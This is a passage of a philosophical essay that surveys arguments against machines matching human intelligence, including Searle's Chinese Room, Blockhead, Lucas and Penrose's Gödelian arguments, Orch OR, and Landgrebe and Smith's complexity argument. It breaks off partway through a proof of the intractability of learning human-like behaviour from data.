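The philosopher Peter Dillard objects that Ross shows at most that we cannot know from the physical facts what someone means. There might still be a physical fact about what they mean. Dillard imagines "schmitosis", a process that matches ordinary cell division for an enormous number of divisions and then starts producing different chromosomes. Everything a cell has done so far may fit both descriptions, but it can still be a fact, without anything non-physical, that the cell is dividing in the ordinary way. Feser replies that the cases are not parallel because cell division has no meaning. That is fair, but the example still shows that a physical process can be of one kind rather than another even when everything it has done so far fits both.

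Wein (2013), in *Purity of Form and Function*, disputes the first premise instead, seeing no good reason to think that logical thinking needs the "pure forms" Ross insists on. This premise seems to be the weakest point of Ross's argument. To do mathematics, people need thoughts definite enough to tell addition from any rival that someone actually proposes, but it is much less obvious that their thoughts must exclude every possible rival.

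Even if the argument succeeds, it sets no limit on what machines can do. Ross writes that "the machine adds the way puppets walk", but he grants that it gets our results, "perhaps even more reliably than we do". In a footnote he claims one advantage for people, that we could understand any theorem of arithmetic, whereas a brain has only finitely many states. But he sets aside "accidents" such as differences in IQ, and real people forget, tire and die before they reach most theorems. A machine that outperformed people at everything would therefore not refute Ross, who argues that the intellect is immaterial and that a machine's performance is not thought.

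### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle reached a similar verdict on computers without appealing to an immaterial mind. In 1980 he imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He uses the rulebook to match the symbols by shape and choose which ones to send back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He thought brains produce understanding through their biology, much as stomachs digest food, and that an artificial system with the same causal powers would understand too.

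The "systems reply" is that Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, he argued, and still not understand Chinese. But his ignorance may not settle the matter, because following rules rich enough to sustain any conversation might produce a second mind with its own beliefs. He might have no more access to that mind than to the processes in his brain that work out English grammar.

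Defenders of the "robot reply" suggest that the symbols mean nothing to Searle because the room cuts them off from the world. They would put the program in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbol for a hamburger had the right connections to hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera signals would reach him as more symbols. He also pointed out that anyone who asks for cameras and arms has already conceded that a program is not enough by itself.

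The "brain simulator reply", which supposes that the program simulates every neuron of a Chinese speaker, comes closest to the emulation argument. Searle imagined a man working a huge network of water pipes, with a valve for every synapse, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Chalmers holds that a system that copies the brain's internal computational structure, and not just its outputs, would also have understanding and consciousness. In one of his arguments, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, so the person's behaviour never changes. If Searle is right, the person's understanding would have to fade or vanish during the process while the person went on insisting that nothing was different. This makes Searle's view look strange but not contradictory, and Searle accepted that something like it could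 happen.

In his reply to critics, Chalmers adds that his case for AI survives even if we equate intelligence with understanding. Emulation and evolution would then give us reason to expect machines with human-level understanding, and later machines with more. This works against a critic who thinks engineers might leave understanding out, but it will not persuade Searle, who denies that an emulation on a computer would understand anything.

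Searle assumes from the start that the Chinese Room answers as well as a person, so better performance could not refute him. *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence and Why It Persists* (2023) lists the Chinese Room first among nine arguments against "strong AI", which it takes to include machines surpassing human performance. Searle's argument gives no reason to doubt that part. If he is right, a superhuman machine could still exist, but running the right program would not be enough to make it understand what it was doing.

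### Every answer in advance

Ned Block objected in 1981 that intelligence depends partly on the internal process that produces a machine's answers. As Grant (2022) explains, a conversation limited to an hour has a finite number of possible opening remarks and responses, so programmers could in principle arrange every sensible conversation in one enormous tree. The machine, which philosophers call "Blockhead", finds the branch that matches the conversation so far and reads out the next line. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, even though it would pass an hour-long Turing test.

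Blockhead is logically possible, but nobody could build it. If a judge types 50 messages and has 1,000 sensible options for each, the machine needs replies for 1,000⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, different conversations. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that converses well must therefore work out most of its replies instead of looking them up. Block's objection refutes the claim that good performance is intelligence by definition, but good performance is still strong evidence of some fairly rich internal process. The objection also gives no reason to think machines in general are unintelligent, since a machine with the right kind of processing would meet Block's standard.

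Block said that any intelligence Blockhead displayed belonged to its programmers. Mind Matters (2019) extends this to every computer, quoting Feser's view that the intelligence lies entirely in the designers and users. That is plausible for a machine that only recites, but harder to believe of a chess program that beats its programmers, because they could not have supplied moves better than any they knew.

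The dispute continues over language models. In a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), a commenter objected to defining general intelligence by the cognitive tasks a system can do, arguing that the objections to using the Turing test as the criterion of intelligence apply here too. Rapaport accepts that language models may not be intelligent, but thinks it matters more whether people believe they are. Whether a machine is called intelligent makes little difference to forecasting what it will do, and even if it outperformed people at everything, that would not settle whether it deserved the label.

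### What the Vatican means by intelligence

*Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document setting out Catholic teaching on AI, credits AI with "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". It objects to using the word "intelligence" in the same sense for people and machines, because AI researchers define intelligence by what a system does, whereas human intelligence is "a faculty that pertains to the person in his or her entirety", including the body, relationships and an openness to truth and goodness. Following Aquinas, the document holds that human intelligence includes both reason, which moves step by step, and intellect, which grasps truth directly. It concludes that people should see AI not as "an artificial form of human intelligence but as a product of it".

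Most of this would still be true if a machine outperformed people at everything. The Vatican already accepts that AI often rivals or surpasses human speed and skill in producing text and images. It also has a moral reason for distinguishing the two senses of "intelligence". If people's value depended on the work they can do, an unconscious patient or a suffering old person would count for less. This is a good reason not to measure human worth by performance, but it is not evidence about what machines can achieve.

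Some of the Vatican's claims do seem to concern performance. It holds that AI remains confined to a "logical-mathematical framework" with inherent limits, and that it cannot currently replicate moral discernment. If moral discernment means giving advice that wise people would endorse, a machine could refute the claim by giving such advice. If it means having a conscience and taking responsibility for one's choices, even excellent advice would not refute the claim.

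Pope Leo XIV has continued this line of teaching. At UNESCO in September 2026, he argued that AI can correlate data but cannot answer what life means (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pope Leo at UNESCO*). The following month, he repeated a passage from his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* that says AI systems have no body, feel no joy or pain, and "do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean" (Marcus, 2026, *Report from the Vatican*). Engineers can give an AI system a robot body, so that difference may not last. The words "from within" make the rest a claim about experience, which a machine could not refute by writing well about friendship or even by behaving like a good friend.

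### Consciousness and living tissue

Some scientists and philosophers also doubt, on non-religious grounds, that computers can have experiences. In 2025 the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that consciousness probably depends on being alive. A computer's program is separate from the hardware that runs it, but Seth thinks a brain can't be divided so cleanly, because what neurons do is tied to keeping themselves and the body alive. In a paper the same year, Block distinguished the computations a brain performs from the biological mechanisms that carry them out. If consciousness requires some of those mechanisms, a machine could perform all the same computations and feel nothing, while an animal with a much simpler brain could be conscious.

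Neither Seth nor Block extends the argument to intelligence. Seth distinguishes intelligence, which is a matter of what a system does, from consciousness, which is a matter of what it feels. He thinks people assume that the two go together because they do in humans. Block's argument likewise concerns only which systems have experiences. Both views are therefore compatible with machines that outperform people at everything.

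The biological view would limit machine performance only if some abilities required consciousness. Blindsight offers some support for this idea. People with blindsight have damage to the visual part of the brain, and can often point to objects they insist they cannot see. But they rarely use this information unless an experimenter asks them to guess, so people seem to use visual information more freely when they see consciously. However, the damage also removes some of the brain's visual processing, and that may explain the loss of ability. If so, a machine could do the processing without having the experience. If a machine outperformed people at everything, then either human abilities do not require consciousness or the machine was conscious, and we could not tell which from its performance alone.

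## Could the mind be physical and still do what no computer can?

Searle thought a computer might answer as well as a person and still understand nothing. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue instead that people can recognise mathematical truths that no computer could establish. They base this argument on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Lucas concluded that nobody can explain the mind as a machine. Penrose concluded that the brain is physical but does something no computer can simulate. If he is right, materialism could be true while the bold physical Church–Turing thesis, on which the emulation argument relies, is false.

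### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so precise that a computer could check any proof in it. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel proved in his first incompleteness theorem that any consistent formal system that can handle addition and multiplication of whole numbers leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved.

Gödel turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Each symbol gets a code, say 6 for "0" and 5 for "=". The formula "0 = 0" then has the codes 6, 5, 6, which we can combine into one number by using them as powers of the first three primes: 2⁶ × 3⁵ × 5⁶ = 243,000,000. Every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from the number. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can have a number too. Whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded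 by another is then a question of arithmetic that a computer can settle.

The next step is to build a sentence that refers to itself. The construction starts with a formula that contains a blank: "If you fill the blank in formula number ___ with that same number, the result has no proof." This formula has its own number, say k. Writing k in the blank produces a sentence about the result of filling the blank in formula k with k, which is that very sentence. It therefore amounts to "This sentence has no proof in the system", although it is written as a claim about whole numbers. Logicians call it the system's Gödel sentence, or G.

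Suppose the system proved G. Some number would code the proof, and the system could confirm this by calculation, so it would also prove that G has a proof. That contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. If the system is consistent, it therefore cannot prove G, and G is true because it is the statement that the system cannot prove G. Adding G as a new axiom only produces a larger system with its own Gödel sentence.

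The condition "if the system is consistent" is important to the argument that follows. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, explains that standard arithmetic is enough to prove "if this system is consistent, then G". A consistent system that proved its own consistency could therefore also prove G, which is impossible. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

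### Lucas's argument

For any program that prints theorems, there is a formal system that proves the same statements, so Gödel's theorem applies to computers. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

1. A machine that models the mind must be able to do arithmetic, and the statements it can produce as true are those that some formal system F can prove.
2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot produce F's Gödel sentence as true.
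3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot. The same goes for every machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Turing had already called this kind of victory petty, since a person beats only one machine at a time. Lucas replied that one at a time is enough. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent names any machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas then finds a truth that the machine cannot prove. If the opponent adds a routine for generating and accepting Gödel sentences, the result is a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Lucas was arguing that minds are different from machines, not better, and he admitted that the unproved truth is trivial and that machines might outdo minds in nearly every other respect.

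Most critics attack step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that much itself. To assert G outright, a person has to know that F is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how hard this can be. If the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is added to ordinary arithmetic as an axiom, the new system is consistent only if the hypothesis is true. Nobody had proved or refuted it by 1961, so Lucas could not have known whether this system was consistent. A mind that could judge the consistency of every system would surpass any computer, but Lucas cannot assume that people have this power, because that is what he is trying to prove.

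Lucas answered that if F models a mind, F must be consistent because we are. People contradict themselves, but they treat contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. Reviewing Penrose's second book on the subject in *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, Putnam (1995) objected that Lucas had confused two statements. One is the everyday claim that mathematicians' methods are consistent, and the other is a hugely complex mathematical statement about a particular program. Someone can be sure that the winning lottery ticket is worth a fortune without knowing that the ticket in her pocket is. She can likewise be sure that her own reasoning is consistent without being able to tell that program F is, even if F matches her reasoning exactly.

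Real mathematicians also make mistakes. Lucas thought that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still have a Gödel sentence, because its corrections would have to follow rules. Putnam replied that Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs that can withdraw their earlier statements. He seems to be right, because the output of such a program is not a list of things it has proved.

### Gödel's weaker conclusion

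Gödel himself was more cautious. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could settle. He allowed that both might be true.

Suppose some machine can produce exactly the mathematical truths that people could in principle prove. Gödel's theorem implies that there is a truth the machine cannot produce, so people cannot prove it either. If the mind is equivalent to a machine, then, some mathematical truths are beyond all human proof. Lucas claimed to have established that the mind surpasses every machine. Gödel believed this too, but he did not think he could prove it, because he could not rule out truths that people will never be able to prove.

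Gödel thought that both alternatives counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every finite machine, he reasoned, it must do more than the brain, which appears to be a finite machine. Penrose avoids this conclusion by denying that the brain works like a computer. If there are mathematical problems we can never solve, Gödel thought, mathematics cannot be our own creation, because creators know everything about what they create. But whoever invented chess did not know whether White can always force a win. Even if he was right, a materialist about minds can accept that mathematical facts do not depend on us.

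Koellner asks whether a better argument could establish Lucas's conclusion. He makes very generous assumptions on Lucas's behalf, treating the mind as an ideal reasoner that proves only truths and knows every truth of basic logic, including some with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Gödel's either-or claim follows from these assumptions. Lucas's does not, as the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson showed by separating three ideas:

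- **Some machine matches the mind.** Reinhardt proved that this is consistent with the assumptions.
- **The mind knows that some machine matches it.** Carlson proved that this is consistent with them too.
- **The mind knows, of one particular machine, that it matches.** Reinhardt proved that this contradicts them.

Even an ideal mind could therefore be a machine and know that it was one, as long as it could not tell which machine it was. Lucas's argument would need a further assumption to rule this out, and Koellner finds none in it.

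### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended a more careful version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The defended version runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose mathematicians find out what is true by following some algorithm F.
2. If they could know that F is sound, meaning that it yields only truths, they would know that its Gödel sentence is true.
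3. F cannot yield that sentence, so mathematicians are not following an algorithm that they can know to be sound.
4. Mathematicians rely only on axioms and rules that they can see to be correct, so they could know that any algorithm they followed was sound.
5. Therefore, they are not following an algorithm.

The first three steps are fairly uncontroversial, but the fourth is not. Putnam imagines the program of an ideal mathematician's brain printed in a volume the size of the New York telephone book. We could write this program down and still not understand it well enough to tell whether it produces only correct proofs, even if every rule the mathematician consciously uses were obviously sound. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, adds that a simulation of a whole brain would be a vast computation that eventually answers "yes" or "no", rather than a neat list of axioms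 and rules.

Penrose (1996) replied to his critics that such an algorithm is logically possible but far-fetched. It would have to handle mathematics beyond the standard axioms of set theory, which was no use to our remote ancestors, so he doubts that natural selection could have produced it. He finds it more plausible that evolution favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he takes to be noncomputable. But evolution could just as well have favoured a computable general capacity to learn and reason that much later turned out to work for set theory. Penrose also argues that if engineers evolved robot mathematicians, people could know the procedures that produced them, however complicated the robots' brains became. That may be so, but people could know how a program came about without knowing that everything it outputs is true.

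The 1994 book also contains a new argument, which does not require anyone to inspect F:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures everything I could prove.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so on this supposition F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the extra statement "I am F".
3. It follows that, if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F, and F′ should be able to prove anything I can derive in this way.
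6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers considers this much better than the earlier arguments, but he objects to step 2's assumption that I can be certain my own reasoning is sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, he showed that such certainty leads to a contradiction even without supposing that I am F. Let Q be the sentence "I do not believe Q". If I believed Q, I would believe that I believed it, and my beliefs would be inconsistent. So if I am consistent, I do not believe Q, which makes Q true. But if I am certain that I am consistent, I can follow this reasoning and conclude that Q is true. I then believe Q, so my beliefs are inconsistent. Penrose's contradiction may therefore come from my certainty that I am sound rather than from the supposition that I am F.

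Penrose replied that we can avoid Chalmers's contradiction by considering only beliefs that a particular computation will never stop. Q is not a claim of that kind, but Penrose's own argument also involves claims about what is true and what I could prove. Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that the argument seems to need notions of truth and knowability that apply to every sentence, including sentences about truth and knowability. The premises are inconsistent if these notions are unrestricted, and under the usual restrictions either the reasoning fails or it needs assumptions that Penrose's opponents can reject. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tested the argument in a formal system that lets truth and provability apply to themselves in a controlled way. In this system, Gödel's either-or claim is provable,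 but neither of its alternatives can be proved or refuted, and Penrose's argument is invalid.

Feferman, one of Penrose's critics, also thinks a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but he says Penrose's argument gives him no further reason to think so.

### Quantum effects in the brain

If the brain does something noncomputable, some physical process in it must be responsible. Ordinary quantum effects would not be enough, because a conventional computer can simulate them, although this may take an impractically long time. Penrose expects that the theory linking quantum physics with the everyday physics of large objects will be noncomputable, but he admits that nobody has found it yet.

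Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that such physics might operate in the brain's microtubules, hollow cylinders that help cells keep their shape and are made of a protein called tubulin. In their theory, called "orchestrated objective reduction" or Orch OR, tubulin molecules enter a superposition, a quantum state that combines two different shapes. Gravity eventually makes the superposition collapse into one shape, and this collapse introduces the noncomputable element. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński say in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that the superposition might last for milliseconds or even up to a second, long enough to influence thought.

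The main objection is that the brain is warm and wet. Particles that collide or otherwise interact with a superposition destroy it by carrying away information about it, a process called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly this would happen. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million ions on both sides at once. Collisions would destroy that state within about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, he considered an electrical disturbance in two places at once along the tube, which would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Speech and thought take between a hundredth of a second and a second, at least a hundred billion times longer.

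Hagan and colleagues agree that quantum states of whole neurons are unlikely, but say that Tegmark's microtubule calculation does not describe Orch OR. He assumed that the two positions were at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule. In Orch OR, the two versions of the protein differ by only about the width of an atomic nucleus, roughly ten million times less. After correcting for this and for the way charge is spread over tubulin, they calculate that the quantum state lasts 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They get longer times by assuming that a gel around the microtubules keeps the nearby water ordered and shields the microtubules.

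| Superposition or process | Duration in seconds |
|---|---|
| Neuron both firing and not firing (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Disturbance in a microtubule (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ |
| Microtubule, corrected for Orch OR (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Microtubule with extra shielding (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| Speech, thought and movement (Tegmark) | 10⁻² to 1 |

The corrections close much of the gap, but without the extra shielding the superposition would still last at most a hundredth as long as a thought. Hagan and colleagues give reasons to think the shielding is possible, but no measurements of it in a living brain.

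Orch OR implies that anaesthetics remove consciousness by disturbing quantum processes in microtubules, so recent experiments have looked for a link between microtubules and anaesthesia. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane. A critical review, *Quantum theories of consciousness*, notes that another team has broadly replicated the effect. This is evidence that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but the drug could work through ordinary chemistry.

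Another experiment measured how far absorbed energy travels through microtubules in solution. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, the distance fell from 6.6 nanometres to 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate and to 5.8 with isoflurane. All three distances are shorter than one unit of tubulin (about 8 nanometres), but Orch OR needs a quantum state that spans huge numbers of these units. The theory also predicts that stronger anaesthetics dampen the quantum effects more, but *Quantum theories of consciousness* reports that only computer modelling has shown this pattern so far.

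Wiest (2025) is more confident in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, citing evidence of a large-scale quantum state in the living human brain that varies with consciousness and working memory. Even if this evidence holds up, it would not show that the brain does anything noncomputable. None of these experiments tests that part of Penrose's theory, so the case for it still depends on the argument from Gödel.

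### What would follow if Penrose were right

An artificial device that was not a computer might use the same noncomputable physics, perhaps by containing microtubules, which researchers already study outside living cells. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, reads Penrose as holding that nobody can build an artificial mind without new physics. That would be a reason to expect a long delay, but not a proof of impossibility. Even Lucas allowed that people might one day build a system complex enough to answer Gödel's questions correctly. He would have called it a mind and no longer a machine, but this is a point about how to use the word "machine".

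Ordinary computers could also surpass people at mathematics even though Gödel's theorem applies to them. The theorem implies that every consistent program for proving theorems misses some truths, but not that people can prove more than the program can. Feferman points out that most everyday mathematics fits into relatively weak formal systems. With unlimited time, a program that worked through all the proofs in such a system would reach most of the theorems that mathematicians have proved, and infinitely many that they never will. The practical problem is finding interesting proofs quickly, and Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that people must always be better at this.

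People may have similar blind spots. The roboticist Hans Moravec offered the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Anyone except Penrose can accept it without making a mistake. Penrose objects that such sentences are too close to the paradox "This sentence is false", and that his argument concerns what mathematicians in general can understand, not what he personally can. Moravec's sentence shows that a blind spot need not make someone a worse mathematician than people who lack it, though it does not refute Penrose's argument.

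Penrose also expected computers to fall short in practice. He thought that sensitive enough questioning would usually reveal a computer's lack of understanding. He did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could hold the "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue" of the robot mathematician in his book. Language models now converse like this, and AI systems proved several long-standing conjectures in 2026. These results count against his practical expectations but do not settle what an ideal mathematician could prove in principle. Even if Penrose is right about the ideal mathematician, a computer could still be better at mathematics than every mathematician who will ever live.

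## Could the brain be too complex to model, or intelligence too hard to build?

Someone who rejects both immaterial minds and Penrose's uncomputable physics can still deny that engineers could build a machine as intelligent as a person. The brain might obey the laws of physics but be too complex for anyone to describe in a program. Or a suitable program might exist, but finding it might take longer than the universe will last. Materialists have made both of these claims about what engineers can do.

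### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

The most thorough argument from complexity comes from Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book that first appeared in 2022 and is now in its second edition. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI software company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Slightly simplified, their argument is:

1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of humans.
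2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate them, and AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) mean that it will never be possible, and they say the same of a machine with the general intelligence of a crow. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they describe their position as a version of strict materialism, so their reasons do not depend on an immaterial mind. They claim that nobody can obtain the right equations for a brain, or the measurements that would have to go into them. They do not claim, as Penrose does, that a computer would be unable to run those equations.

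By a "complex" system they mean more than a complicated one. A computer chip is complicated, but its designers can calculate what it will do. To predict how planets pull on one another, an astronomer needs little more than their masses, positions and velocities. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, offers the weather and the stock market as examples of the other kind, and lists seven features that the book attributes to complex systems:

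- The parts and their interactions change over time, as when new companies join the stock market and old ones fail.
- Different kinds of parts interact in different ways, and a part can change its role.
- Several physical forces act at once.
- A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down, as sunlight does for the weather.
- The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
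- The system is chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones.
- The system is non-ergodic, which means that averages over its possible states do not predict the path it will take.

Non-ergodicity matters most to their case against machine learning. They illustrate it with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so wealth averaged over many players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the typical player ends with about 50 cents, and the expected holding is about $13,000 only because a few players get extremely lucky.

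A learning program adjusts itself until it makes few errors on its training examples. In statistical theory, the guarantee of few errors on new cases holds only if those cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning each kind of case is as likely to appear as it was in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep changing, so this condition always fails for human intelligence.

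However, a computer can simulate Peters's gamble in a few lines of code, so being non-ergodic does not by itself make a process impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, which they think lack the regular patterns a model would need. Their case depends on showing that brains lack these patterns too. Even if the theory's guarantee does not hold, a program may still do well on new cases. People also learn from a past that differs from the future, with no guarantee that what they learned will still apply.

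### Does a machine need a perfect model?

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". To conclude that AGI is impossible, they would also have to prove that no other type of model could exist, and Rapaport finds no such proof. He adds that they come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively. Under that definition, step 4 is automatically true, but step 5 assumes what they need to prove about the brain. He also notes that the experts they cite on complex systems reject the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and call them "algorithmic".

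Landgrebe and Smith anticipate an appeal to new mathematics. They reply that the advance would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that physicists as good as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded it would never come. They compare the hope for AGI to the hope for a perpetual motion machine. But no law rules out better models of the brain the way well-tested laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion. The failures of great physicists are a reason to expect slow progress, but they don't prove that there will be none.

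Rapaport's other objection is that a machine may not need such an accurate model. Landgrebe and Smith say that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine meant to replace people at complex tasks in natural environments, and that self-driving cars need the reliability of mathematical proof. Human drivers are not that reliable. Rapaport thinks the cars should be judged by whether they have fewer serious accidents than people do. He also doubts that engineers need to copy the brain's internal steps, since a machine that got equally good results another way would be enough. This seems right for the question of surpassing human performance, and it undermines step 2 as well as step 3.

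Landgrebe and Smith insist that the whole system must be copied, because drugs and psychiatric illness can damage a person's thinking by disturbing only part of the brain's activity. This shows that a brain needs its own parts to work properly, but not that a different machine would need the same ones. Electric cars, for example, run without the spark plugs that petrol cars need.

One of two separate arguments Simon finds in the book is that people cope with complex surroundings, and that a machine could do so only if it had adequate models of them. He asks in what sense people cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes. Our best tools for dealing with hurricanes are arguably computer models, which are imperfect. If imperfect models are enough for coping, a machine can have them too. If they are not, people cannot cope either, and a machine can match us without coping.

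The other argument is that building an AGI would require emulating the brain, which is too complex to model. Simon replies that emulating a particular system is different from making a new system of the same type. Nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Preserving one person's mind in an emulation might require an extremely accurate model of that person's brain, but an AGI would only have to be another system with human-level intelligence.

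The later paper replies to the claim that a computer could simulate a brain because the brain is physical, though it does not answer Simon directly. Landgrebe and Smith say that the simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path through an unpredictable world and give no general model of it. The number of particles is a serious obstacle to copying a particular brain atom by atom, but less so to building a new mind. A living person also follows only one path and has no general model of the world. A machine that handled an unpredictable world as well as one person does would already have human-level intelligence.

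Simon also questions whether computers lack the relevant complexity. In John Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules for switching squares on a grid on and off produce patterns that change in intricate ways. Neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units, show several of the seven features as they learn. Researchers can also grow clusters of living brain cells, which Simon thinks would certainly qualify even if nothing on a computer does. But he agrees that we don't yet know how human intelligence uses the brain's complexity.

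### The prediction about conversation

Language gives the clearest test of Landgrebe and Smith's position, because they consider mastery of it both necessary and sufficient for AGI. Their book's chapter "Why machines will not master human language" ends with a section on why conversation machines are "doomed to fail". Every conversation creates its own context, and the speakers' intentions shift as they talk. They conclude, in a passage that Rapaport quotes, that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

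OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the book came out. Language models now follow changes of topic in long conversations and usually infer what a speaker has left unsaid. They learned to do this largely from samples of human writing, which Landgrebe and Smith had argued would never be adequate. Landgrebe and Smith can still deny that the models have *mastered* language, and in 2026 they described them as partial models that produce mostly correct syntax. But correct syntax alone would not let a model answer questions about a document that was not in its training data. The book's prediction has held up poorly, unless "mastery" means a standard that many people don't meet.

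They argue in their 2026 paper that high test scores are poor evidence of general ability. That February, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on a harder test that used privately held code when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on the older test.

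Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, which is a good reason to distrust that test. But some of the flaws the audit found made models look worse, because the tests rejected programs that worked. Memory also cannot explain how a machine solves a problem that nobody had solved before. Later in the same month as Landgrebe and Smith's paper, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes the conjecture in detail. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that they always expected AI to do well where explicit rules apply, as they do in mathematics. Ordinary conversation is a fairer test of their theory, and their most specific prediction was about it.

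### A proof that AGI is out of reach?

Some critics accept that thinking is computation but argue that engineers could never find the right program. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is "intractable". Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

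The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A that fits in her computer's memory and behaves at least slightly as people do. If B is the set of possible behaviours and Bₛ contains those that people might show in situation s, the program must satisfy

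Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability of doing so by guessing. If people might show 5 of 100 possible behaviours, guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time. The extra amount ε(n) can be tiny, provided it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n, the length of the description of a situation. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success is not negligible in the same sense.

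van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. To prove that it is intractable, they use another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here a computer receives examples that each carry the label 0 or 1, along with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some small, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The computer has to find out which. The proof then runs as follows:

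1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give her method the labelled examples, treating each example as a situation and its label as the behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples, and repeat the whole process enough times to make bad luck unlikely.
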